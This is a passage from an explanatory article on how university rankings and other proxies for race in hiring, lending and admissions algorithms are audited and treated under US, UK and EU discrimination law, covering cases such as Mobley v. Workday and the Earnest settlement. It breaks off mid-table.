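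The audit found a disparity in the model as a whole but did not determine how much of it came from borrowers' colleges. Retraining the model with only the education variables removed would have addressed that question more directly.

The National Law Review describes a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose models reportedly used the loan default rate of each applicant's college. Regulators alleged that this led to worse results for some racial groups and that the company had not tested its models for such disparities.

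### Ten years of applications in computer science

An auditor can begin before anyone builds a model. In *Can AI Transform Graduate Computer Science Admissions?* (2025), Prakash and Seyam of Virginia Tech studied 9,315 applications to master's and doctoral programmes in computer science at a public research university from 2014 to 2024. They looked for patterns that a model trained on the committee's decisions might learn.

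One study searched for combinations of demographic traits with unusually high or low admission rates. It measured each group's lift, which is the group's admission rate divided by the rate for all applicants.

| Group | Outcome | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the United States | Accepted | 2.46 |
| Born in the United States and white | Accepted | 2.67 |
| Born in China | Accepted | 1.17 |
| Born in India | Rejected | 1.23 |

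The lifts for acceptance and rejection are not directly comparable, because the programmes accepted only about 36% of applicants in an average year. At that rate, the table implies that they accepted nearly 90% of US-born applicants and just over 20% of those born in India, for an adverse impact ratio of roughly a quarter.

Prakash and Seyam also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the committee's decisions. Its most important features included test scores and grades, but also age, citizenship, country of birth and race. These features helped predict the decisions, but that doesn't mean the committee used them. Some of the importance was probably an artefact, because most applicants had left the questions about military service and first-generation status blank, and the model may have learned from the placeholder for a missing answer.

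The data did not include the applicant's previous university, so the study cannot show whether a ranking stood in for race. Country of birth may instead have stood in for university prestige. A committee that favoured well-known American universities would accept more US-born applicants, and a model without university names could attribute the preference to country of birth. Prakash and Seyam suggest that some successful US applicants may have come from the same university or other well-recognised ones.

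Small numbers would limit any test for US minority groups. Only 883 applicants over the ten years were US citizens. About 6% of them reported being Black, which is around 50 people, or five a year. The number of applicants who did not state their race also rose by 66% between 2023 and 2024, after the Supreme Court's ruling on affirmative action.

For the thesis *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*, Prakash (2025) trained a neural network on admissions data and found that it substantially amplified existing disparities by gender and citizenship. Adjusting the training data or the model's outputs reduced the disparities by different amounts for different groups, but demographic features still influenced the decisions. If the university added each applicant's previous institution to these records, an auditor could retrain the model with and without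 that information and see how much of the gap by country of birth remained.

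## When is a ranking in a hiring model unlawful discrimination?

An audit can show that a university's rank correlates with race, but whether an employer may use the rank depends on why the employer chose it, how it affects each racial group and what it predicts about job performance. The main US law on the subject, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers employers with at least 15 employees. It forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a racial group without adequate justification. A person's university is not a protected characteristic, so an employer may prefer graduates of famous universities unless the preference breaks one of these two rules.

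### Choosing universities because of race

If an employer set its software to reject everyone from an HBCU because it wanted fewer Black employees, that would be disparate treatment, even if the model contained no data on race. It would not matter that about a quarter of HBCU students are not Black. The employer also could not defend the rule as a business necessity, because Title VII does not allow that defence to intentional discrimination.

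Whether using rank is disparate treatment depends more on the employer's reason than on how strongly rank correlates with race. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old worker shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because the pension depended on years of service. The firing would have been age discrimination if the company had used pension status as a stand-in for age. Similarly, an employer that gives weight to rank because it believes graduates of top-ranked universities do better work is not committing disparate treatment, even if it knows this will exclude more Black applicants.

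The intent requirement is hard to apply to fitted models because nobody chooses each weight. If a model penalises an HBCU because race was left out of the model, the developer may never have thought about the college. A language model that infers race from Howard's name and changes its answer comes closer to treating someone differently because of race, but courts have not settled how the intent requirement applies to it. The experiments in which models favoured HBCU affiliates raise the same question for applicants with Georgetown or Emory on their CVs. White applicants can sue too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not face a higher standard of proof.

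### From a high school diploma to a university's rank

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of a bad motive. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power had kept Black employees at a North Carolina power station in its lowest-paid department. In 1965, as Title VII took effect, the company began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of that department and added two general aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work in other departments.

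In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The ratio of 0.35 is close to the 0.33 ratio between the two groups' shares of top-tier degrees in the invented pool. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule were still doing the better jobs well, so the company could not show that the work required a diploma. The Court ruled that an employer must show that a requirement with this kind of effect is related to the job.

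Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and divided the burden of proof between the two sides.

| Step | Who has to prove it | Question about a university's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Applicant | Does the use of rank cause a racial gap in selection? |
| Business necessity | Employer | Is this use of rank related to the job and consistent with business necessity? |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Applicant | Could the employer meet the same need with a smaller gap, and does it refuse to? |

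The tier-only model from the invented pool would probably fail at the disparity step because its ratio is 0.64 and the gap is statistically significant. The applicant also has to identify the practice that causes the gap, which is easy with a rule about diplomas but harder with a model that has hundreds of features. However, if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII lets the applicant challenge the whole process as one practice. This exception matters most for language models, which have no separate weight on rank to challenge.

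A fair overall result doesn't necessarily protect an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, and the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed a claim by Black employees who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects individuals as well as groups. An employer that rejects everyone below a certain university rank could face the same argument, even if group B's longer experience helps its members later in the process. The argument is weaker against a model that adds up points, since nobody fails on rank alone.

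The four-fifths rule, which treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, matters less than its fame suggests. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it involves few people. Courts aren't bound by the rule and often rely on significance tests instead, so a ratio of 0.81 doesn't guarantee that a model is lawful.

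At the second step, the employer has to justify using rank for the particular job. Rank might predict performance among research scientists but not among help-desk staff. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer can rely on a study showing that a selection procedure correlates with job performance, normally at the 5% significance level. In the pool, top-tier graduates are 16 percentage points more likely than others to perform well, a correlation of about 0.16. An employer would need performance records for roughly 140 people to have an even chance of getting a significant result with a correlation that size, and more if it had hired mostly from one tier. Showing that rank predicts past hiring decisions would be much weaker evidence.

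### What counts as an alternative

The third step depends on what else the employer could do. Suppose it has 204 places to fill from the pool of 1,000 and that, as before, 36% of top-tier applicants and 20% of the others would perform well. The last two rows of the table add a work test. Whatever their group or university, 60% of applicants who would perform well pass the test, as do 15% of those who would not.

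| How the employer fills 204 places | Hires who perform well | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier only | 73 | 0.33 |
| 50% of the top tier and 10% of the others | 62 | 0.64 |
| 32.2% of the top tier and 16.2% of the others | 54 | 0.85 |
| At random | 49 | 1.00 |
| Random choice among those who pass the test | 114 | 0.94 |
| Top-tier applicants who pass the test, then others who pass | 118 | 0.86 |

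Giving the top tier a smaller advantage raises the ratio from 0.64 to 0.85 but results in eight fewer good hires, so the employer could reasonably argue that this doesn't meet its needs equally well. The test is a much stronger alternative because it nearly doubles the number of good hires and almost closes the gap. An employer that refused to use it would need a good reason, such as its cost.

Once the test is in use, the case for also using rank is weak. Taking top-tier applicants first adds three or four good hires out of 204 and lowers the ratio from 0.94 to 0.86. Title VII has no formula for deciding whether that gain justifies the lower ratio.

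With software, an alternative can also be another version of the same model, like those that Upstart's auditors looked for. A developer trains versions with different features and settings, discards any whose error on new applicants exceeds a chosen limit, and takes the one with the smallest racial gap from those that remain. Another method is to include the gap in the total that the fitting procedure minimises:

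prediction error + c × gap between groups

A larger c allows more error in exchange for a smaller gap. The search might compare models that use a university's exact rank, its tier, a school score, or no information about the university.

Some of the apparent improvement will be due to luck. The measured gap in a sample of 1,000 applicants is uncertain by about three points in either direction. If 100 models all had a true gap of eight points and their sampling errors were independent, the model with the smallest measured gap would, on average, appear to have no gap. Real models' errors are correlated because developers test them on the same applicants, so luck has a smaller effect, but a developer should still check the chosen model on new data.

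Lawyers disagree about whether employers must search for less discriminatory alternatives. Title VII requires the applicant to prove that an alternative exists and that the employer "refuses" to adopt it, which suggests that the employer must first know about it. But applicants seldom have access to the model or its training data. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim et al., 2024) argues that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search, because equally accurate models with smaller disparities usually exist. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives when they study a procedure's validity.

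The objection to a broad duty to search for alternatives is that the search could go on indefinitely, since a developer can always train another model. The dispute over Upstart's lending model was largely about how much accuracy a company should give up once someone has found an alternative. Limiting the duty to a reasonable search and stating the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance would avoid much of this difficulty.

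Title VII also limits how an employer may narrow a gap. It forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, so an employer could not add points to Black applicants' scores to offset the effect of rank. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after they showed that no Black candidates would be promoted immediately. The Supreme Court ruled for the white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well, holding that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to make it fair to everyone. By analogy, comparing models before using one is safer than replacing a model after seeing whom it would hire.

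### Mobley v. Workday

No US court has yet ruled on whether using university rank in a hiring model is lawful under these tests. The closest case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which the plaintiff's degree from an HBCU is part of his argument. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

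Mobley has a finance degree from Morehouse and has worked in finance, customer service and IT support. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of these applications. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He also says he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

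Mobley alleged that hiring software can detect race through information such as "zip code, college attended, and membership in certain groups". Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have identified him as Black and over 40 from his degree from Morehouse, an HBCU, his 1995 graduation and his long work history. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. No court has found that Workday's tools inferred Mobley's race or gave any weight to Morehouse's name.

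Workday argued that Title VII did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor. At a hearing, Lin asked its lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sold a tool that screened out every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling the employers who used it. The lawyer conceded that employers who didn't know about the screening could not be sued for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination unless the law also covered the vendor. Mobley had not accused Workday of knowingly selling such a tool.

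Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. By contrast, she said, if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and remove those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the program takes no part in the decision. Under this reasoning, a vendor that sells a model trained to score universities could probably be liable as an agent, but a company that only publishes a ranking probably could not.

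The July 2024 order allowed the disparate impact claims to continue and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination based on race and age. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. He may ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent in the material Workday has to hand over.

The run of rejections was enough to start the case but would be weak proof of racial bias. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who sent 100 independent applications would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting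 no offers. For someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time, the chance of getting none would be 13%. Rejections in the middle of the night suggest that software made the decision, but they aren't evidence that race played a part.

### From one applicant to millions

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. Lin's order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job advertisement and the applicant's materials, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that another tool can learn that an employer dislikes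 certain candidates from a protected group and recommend them less often. If he is right, that tool would reproduce past favouritism, as described for models trained on a committee's decisions.

Three more plaintiffs have since joined the suit, which now includes claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the California claims, including those of people who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She did dismiss one race claim, a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans that another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, had added without the court's permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Mobley's race claim was unaffected. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately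 over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action on behalf of other applicants. They argue that Workday's tools repeat past bias because Workday trains them on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. They also argue that Morehouse could have indicated Mobley's race.

Workday denies all the claims. A spokesperson told HR Dive that customers control their own hiring and that the technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". But a degree is both a job qualification and possible evidence of race, so a tool that looks only at qualifications could still use a proxy for race.

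Workday opposed the class request on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that a class would combine applicants whose experiences had little in common, because the three challenged tools came from two companies, were trained on different data and work only if a customer turns them on. Workday also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, saying there is no evidence that its tools scored most of them.

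Workday questions whether the challenged features caused the plaintiffs' rejections, because the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers have rejected them, so their accounts would include many rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features did harm. Comparing selection rates by race among all applicants, with each feature on and off, would be much more informative.

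Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she certifies a class, the plaintiffs could sue together, but they would still have to prove disparate impact.

### A settlement over colleges' default rates

The closest enforcement case is the Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest, mentioned earlier, in which the state's attorney general directly challenged a school score. The $2.5 million settlement was announced in July 2025. Earnest's model used a college's default rate, the share of its former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting repayment. The attorney general alleged that using this rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who are more likely than white applicants to have attended colleges with high default rates.

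A college's default rate depends partly on family wealth, since graduates whose parents can help with payments are less likely to default. Someone with a good income and a clean credit record could therefore get a worse loan offer because of other graduates' finances. A lender could instead use the applicant's own income and credit history, which it already has, though the college's rate might still add some accuracy.

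The settlement also covered other complaints, including a rule that rejected applicants based on immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair results and report to the state, but it did not admit wrongdoing. No court decided whether Earnest's use of default rates was unlawful, so the case does not set a precedent for employers, though it shows what a regulator was willing to challenge.

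### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has since largely stopped pursuing cases of this kind. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the EEOC to take all "appropriate action" to remove such claims from its enforcement work. The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based on disparate impact, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat.

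On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on "an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The office would impose liability only when unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination, according to a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

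This would change the second step the most. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* explains that the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". An applicant who challenged university rank would probably lose under that standard, because a degree from a selective university is at least plausibly related to most graduate jobs. Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has applied disparate impact for decades without finding a conflict with the Constitution. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*.

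Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. An applicant still has to file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state, but can then sue without the agency's support. An applicant who wins a disparate impact claim under Title VII can get back pay and a change in the employer's practice, but not damages for distress or punitive damages. Applicants therefore have little financial reason to sue alone, which makes class actions such as Mobley's more important.

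The EEOC may soon remove the four-fifths rule from its regulations. The agency planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. Auditors could still calculate the ratio and courts could still consider it, but employers would lose familiar federal guidance on defending a selection procedure.

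The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and job category. Companies have filed these reports since 1966 (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports don't cover applicants, so they can't show whether a model treated universities unfairly. But they do show when a company's workforce differs greatly from the local labour market, which can be the first reason to examine how it hires.

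### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's civil rights regulations have applied explicitly to automated hiring systems since October 2025. They forbid systems that discriminate, including through a proxy, which they define as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A court would have to decide how close the correlation must be. An HBCU's name would be a strong candidate for a proxy, while the top-tier label in the invented pool has a correlation of only 0.18 with group membership. An employer might still be liable for the label's unequal effects even if it did not count as a proxy. Under the regulations, whether an employer tested for bias is also relevant to a claim, and employers must keep data from these systems for four years.

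Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on a protected group. The law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. It does not mention universities, so an applicant challenging a model's use of university rankings would rely on the broader ban on discriminatory effects.

Colorado has moved away from a similar approach. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers and developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators delayed the act until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires notice, explanations of unfavourable decisions, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review. An applicant could learn from an explanation that their university's standing counted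 against them, but would have to use other laws to challenge this as discrimination.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

British and EU law call the equivalent of disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, it occurs when an employer applies a criterion to everyone, it puts people of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can't show that the criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no four-fifths rule. The claimant has to define the disadvantaged group carefully, because Chinese and Black students in Britain attend highly ranked universities at very different rates.

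Claimants do not have to explain why the disadvantage exists. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for unknown reasons. The court held that proof of the disparity was enough to require the employer to justify the test. This principle would help someone challenging a model whose workings are hard to inspect.

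Hiring strong employees would count as a legitimate aim, so most cases about university rank would depend on whether using rank is a proportionate way to achieve it. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), a police force required a law degree for its highest grade of legal adviser. An experienced adviser in his sixties could not have finished the degree before he retired. The Supreme Court held that the rule put his age group at a disadvantage and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether the rule was appropriate and reasonably necessary.

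A British tribunal would ask the same about the top-tier label. It would weigh the benefit to the employer against the harm to group B, and consider whether the employer could achieve its aim in a less discriminatory way. The work test would again be strong evidence against relying on tier. Under the Equality Act, the employer has to address alternatives as part of its justification, so the claimant does not have to prove separately that one exists, as they would under Title VII.

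The EU's Race Equality Directive uses a similar test and covers jobs and education. Its protection can extend to people outside the disadvantaged ethnic group. An electricity company in Bulgaria placed meters about six metres above the ground only in districts where most residents were Roma. In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage. Britain added a comparable rule to the Equality Act in 2024. On this reasoning, the HBCU's three non-Black graduates in the invented pool could also challenge a penalty on the school's name.

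The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies software that screens job applicants or decides admissions to education as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how their systems work and allow for human oversight. A developer that included a school score would therefore have to consider how it affects different ethnic groups. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

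Applicants in the EU can already use data protection law to find out whether a school score affected them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit checks, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach a result about them, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

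## How does US law treat rankings and other proxies in admissions?

An employer can be liable under Title VII for using a ranking that disadvantages Black applicants without good reason, even if nobody there was thinking about race. A university that uses the same ranking to score PhD applicants faces much less legal risk. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by any institution that takes federal money, which includes nearly all private universities. Both prohibit only intentional discrimination, so a rejected applicant has to show that the university used the ranking because of race.

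In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC had failed a verbal test at about four times the rate of white applicants. A similar disparity had helped Duke Power's employees win under Title VII five years earlier, but the police applicants based their claim on the Constitution.

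Even a strong proxy doesn't prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although about 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court asked whether legislators had adopted the preference because it would exclude women or merely in spite of that effect. The top-tier label in the invented pool is only weakly correlated with group membership, so it would be far weaker evidence of a racial purpose. An applicant would need other evidence, such as messages between admissions staff, an unexplained change in procedure or a history of exclusion. As with hiring models, intent is even harder to prove when nobody chose the school score.

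### The end of the Title VI effects rules

For decades, federal regulations went further than Title VI itself. A rule first issued in 1964 barred recipients of federal money from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had discriminatory effects, whatever their purpose. A university could have broken that rule if it relied, without a good academic reason, on a ranking that had a large racial effect.

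In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that private individuals could not sue to enforce the effects regulations. Martha Sandoval had sued Alabama for offering its driving test only in English. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After that, a rejected applicant could only complain to a federal agency, which could investigate and ultimately cut off the university's funding.

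Since 2025, federal agencies have been closing that route too. Executive Order 14281 directed them to repeal their Title VI rules on discriminatory effects. The Department of Justice (2025) did so on December 10, effective the same day, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. On July 23, 2026, the Education Department, the most important agency for admissions, announced that it was removing its own provisions. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department will no longer treat a school policy's unequal effects as discrimination unless they are intentional. Officials had applied the old standard most notably to school discipline, so the practical loss to university applicants may be smaller than the legal one.

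The Department of Justice argued that a regulation cannot forbid what the statute allows. It also objected, as it later did to the EEOC's guidelines, that the risk of liability pushes institutions to balance their numbers by race. Defenders of the old rules can reply that *Sandoval* did not strike them down, and that a large gap with no academic explanation may be the only visible sign of discrimination that nobody will admit to. A few states, including California and Illinois, still let people sue some public bodies over unequal effects under state law.

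### When a university wants a proxy

A university that is indifferent to race can still cause harm by using a ranking. Another university might choose a neutral criterion partly because it will admit more Black and Hispanic students, and that motive can help a challenger meet the requirement to prove intent.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court found that the race-conscious programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina had goals too vague for a court to measure, relied on racial stereotypes and had no end point. It also reasoned that, because places are limited, favouring some applicants for their race disadvantages applicants of other races. Universities may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, but the Court warned that they may not use indirect means to achieve what the ruling forbids.

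In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court did not make clear whether choosing a race-neutral criterion to increase diversity counts as considering race indirectly. Justices Thomas, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, all in the majority, wrote separate opinions that seemed to accept some race-neutral ways of widening access. But if a court finds that a neutral criterion has a racially discriminatory purpose, the university must pass strict scrutiny by showing that the policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Harvard failed to show this for its race-conscious admissions policy.

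### Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County

The best-known test of this question involves Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology (TJ), a public school in Fairfax County, Virginia, that had few Black and Hispanic pupils. In 2020 the county's school board rewrote TJ's admissions policy, dropping the entrance exams and setting aside places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. The new policy also gave credit to applicants who were poor, were learning English or came from a middle school that had sent few pupils to TJ. Scorers did not see applicants' names or race. In the first year, the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, while the Black and Hispanic shares rose.

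A group of parents sued and won in the district court, but in May 2023 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the board. Judge Robert King, writing for the majority, concluded that the new policy did not disadvantage Asian Americans, who were about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers under it. He thought that comparing the new figures with the old ones would turn the previous policy's results into a quota. He also found no evidence that the board had wanted to harm Asian Americans rather than admit a wider range of pupils.

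Judge Allison Jones Rushing, in dissent, thought the comparison with the previous year was right because it showed the effect of the change. Only the Asian American share had fallen. She also pointed to evidence that the board had set out to change the school's racial makeup, including a message in which one member acknowledged an "anti asian feel" to some of the discussion.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the majority's reasoning would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that still did well afterwards. Later that year, another federal appeals court took a view closer to the dissent's in a case about New York City's selective high schools. It held that someone harmed by a policy adopted to disadvantage their race can sue even if their group as a whole still does well. Whether a neutral policy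 is lawful may therefore depend partly on which court hears the challenge.

### Federal guidance and the end of Landscape

In July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued strict Justice Department guidance for institutions that receive federal money. It treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an institution chooses it because it correlates with race, or applies it to help or harm a racial group. One example is recruiting from particular places or institutions mainly because of their racial makeup. A doctoral programme that began visiting HBCUs to attract more Black applicants could fit that description, while one that visited them for their strong physics departments should not.

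The guidance is not binding law, but it comes from a department that can investigate and sue universities. The guidance also recommended that institutions check the racial impact of their neutral criteria. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this is in tension with the December rule, in which the same department complained that the risk of liability forced institutions to do such checks. A university that follows the advice will create a record showing that it knew a criterion's racial effects. Under *Feeney*, that knowledge is not enough to prove intent, but a plaintiff would cite the record as evidence.

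In September 2025 the College Board, which runs the SAT, withdrew its Landscape tool. Landscape gave admissions officers information about an applicant's high school and neighbourhood, such as typical incomes, and showed how the applicant's SAT score compared with others at the same school. It contained no data on race, and no court had ruled it unlawful. The College Board attributed the decision to changing federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information. Colleges can collect much of what Landscape provided themselves, but without it they find it harder to judge applicants against the opportunities they had.

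In November 2026 the Justice and Education Departments withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents, including advice for colleges on race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

### Could a university be sued for dropping a ranking?

Suppose a graduate programme uses the tier-only model to fill 204 places from the invented pool, then replaces tier with evidence that does not separate the groups.

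| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Places with the tier-only model | 176 | 28 |
| Places without tier | 163 | 41 |
| Change | −7% | +46% |
| Selection rate without tier | 20.4% | 20.4% |

The new policy does not disadvantage group A under the TJ majority's approach, because both groups now have the same selection rate, but it does under the dissent's, because group A has lost 13 places. Under either approach, a plaintiff would still have to prove intent, and the programme's own records would be the strongest evidence. If the minutes show that a committee tried several formulas and kept the one that admitted the most people from group B, the plaintiff could argue that the committee used the absence of tier as a substitute for race.

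A programme that stops giving extra points for attending a famous university has a good defence, because nobody is entitled to those points and the same rule applies to every applicant. It may also have an academic reason, such as finding that prestige adds little to its other evidence. Even the Justice Department maintains that Title VI permits neutral policies with unequal results when there is no discriminatory intent.

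A programme that drops a ranking for this academic reason is probably fairly safe legally, and safer if it recorded the finding before looking at the racial effects.

Adjusting a ranking is riskier than dropping it, especially if the adjustment refers to race. Upstart's lending model, for example, rescaled graduates' incomes for minority-serving colleges. If a university did the same, its formula would explicitly refer to race, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The university could more easily defend giving extra points to graduates of any college with low spending per student, provided its real concern was resources.

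### How well can neutral information replace race?

In practice, a proxy chosen to increase diversity also gives much of its benefit to students outside the groups it is meant to help. Long (2015), in *The Promise and Peril for Universities Using Correlates of Race in Admissions*, measured how well information other than race identifies Black, Hispanic and Native American students. For each data set, Long estimated every student's probability of belonging to one of these groups, then tagged the students with the highest probabilities until the number tagged matched the actual number of minority students.

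| Data | Characteristics used | Correct by chance | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants to the University of Texas at Austin, 1998–2000 | 33 | 19.0% | 53.9% |
| US residents aged 15 to 17, 2011 | 35 | 34.7% | 64.1% |
| US tenth-graders, 2002 | 195 | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| The same tenth-graders, without the most problematic questions | 171 | 28.6% | 75.7% |

With the information the Texas university already held, nearly half the model's tags were wrong, and it missed nearly half the minority applicants. The most useful item was the average test score at the applicant's high school, a measure similar to a university's rank. Tags based on the tenth-grade survey were much more accurate, largely because the survey asked about friends. When the model used only whether a student's best friend belonged to a minority group, 74.5% of its tags were correct, but a university that asked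 this would invite lawsuits and false answers.

University tier does far worse on the same measure. If 200 people from outside the top tier in the invented pool were picked at random and tagged as group B, 24.3% of the tags would be correct, compared with 20% by chance. The groups differ by only 20 percentage points on tier, so a university would have to award 50 points to everyone from outside the top tier to give group B an average advantage of 10 points through tier alone. Three quarters of the people receiving those points would be from group A. Long argues more generally that a weak proxy needs a larger weight than race itself did, which moves the university further from the class it would otherwise have chosen.

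Long also shows why the formula alone doesn't determine whether a policy is race-neutral. Suppose a university gives points for low family income and for attending a high school with many poor pupils. Courts would probably accept the policy if its purpose was to help poor students, but they might not if the university reached the same weights by running a regression to predict race. Long was writing when universities could still consider race in limited ways, and the 2023 ruling makes the regression approach legally riskier.

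### Removing race from an admissions algorithm

Lee, Harvey and colleagues, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, tested what happens when a college removes race from a selection model. They used 59,833 first-year applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. Like GRADE, their model learned to predict past admissions decisions. They trained it on three years of applications and tested it on the 15,540 from 2022–23, treating the highest-scoring 20% as the pool that staff would read first.

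| | With race | Without race | Without race or other background features |
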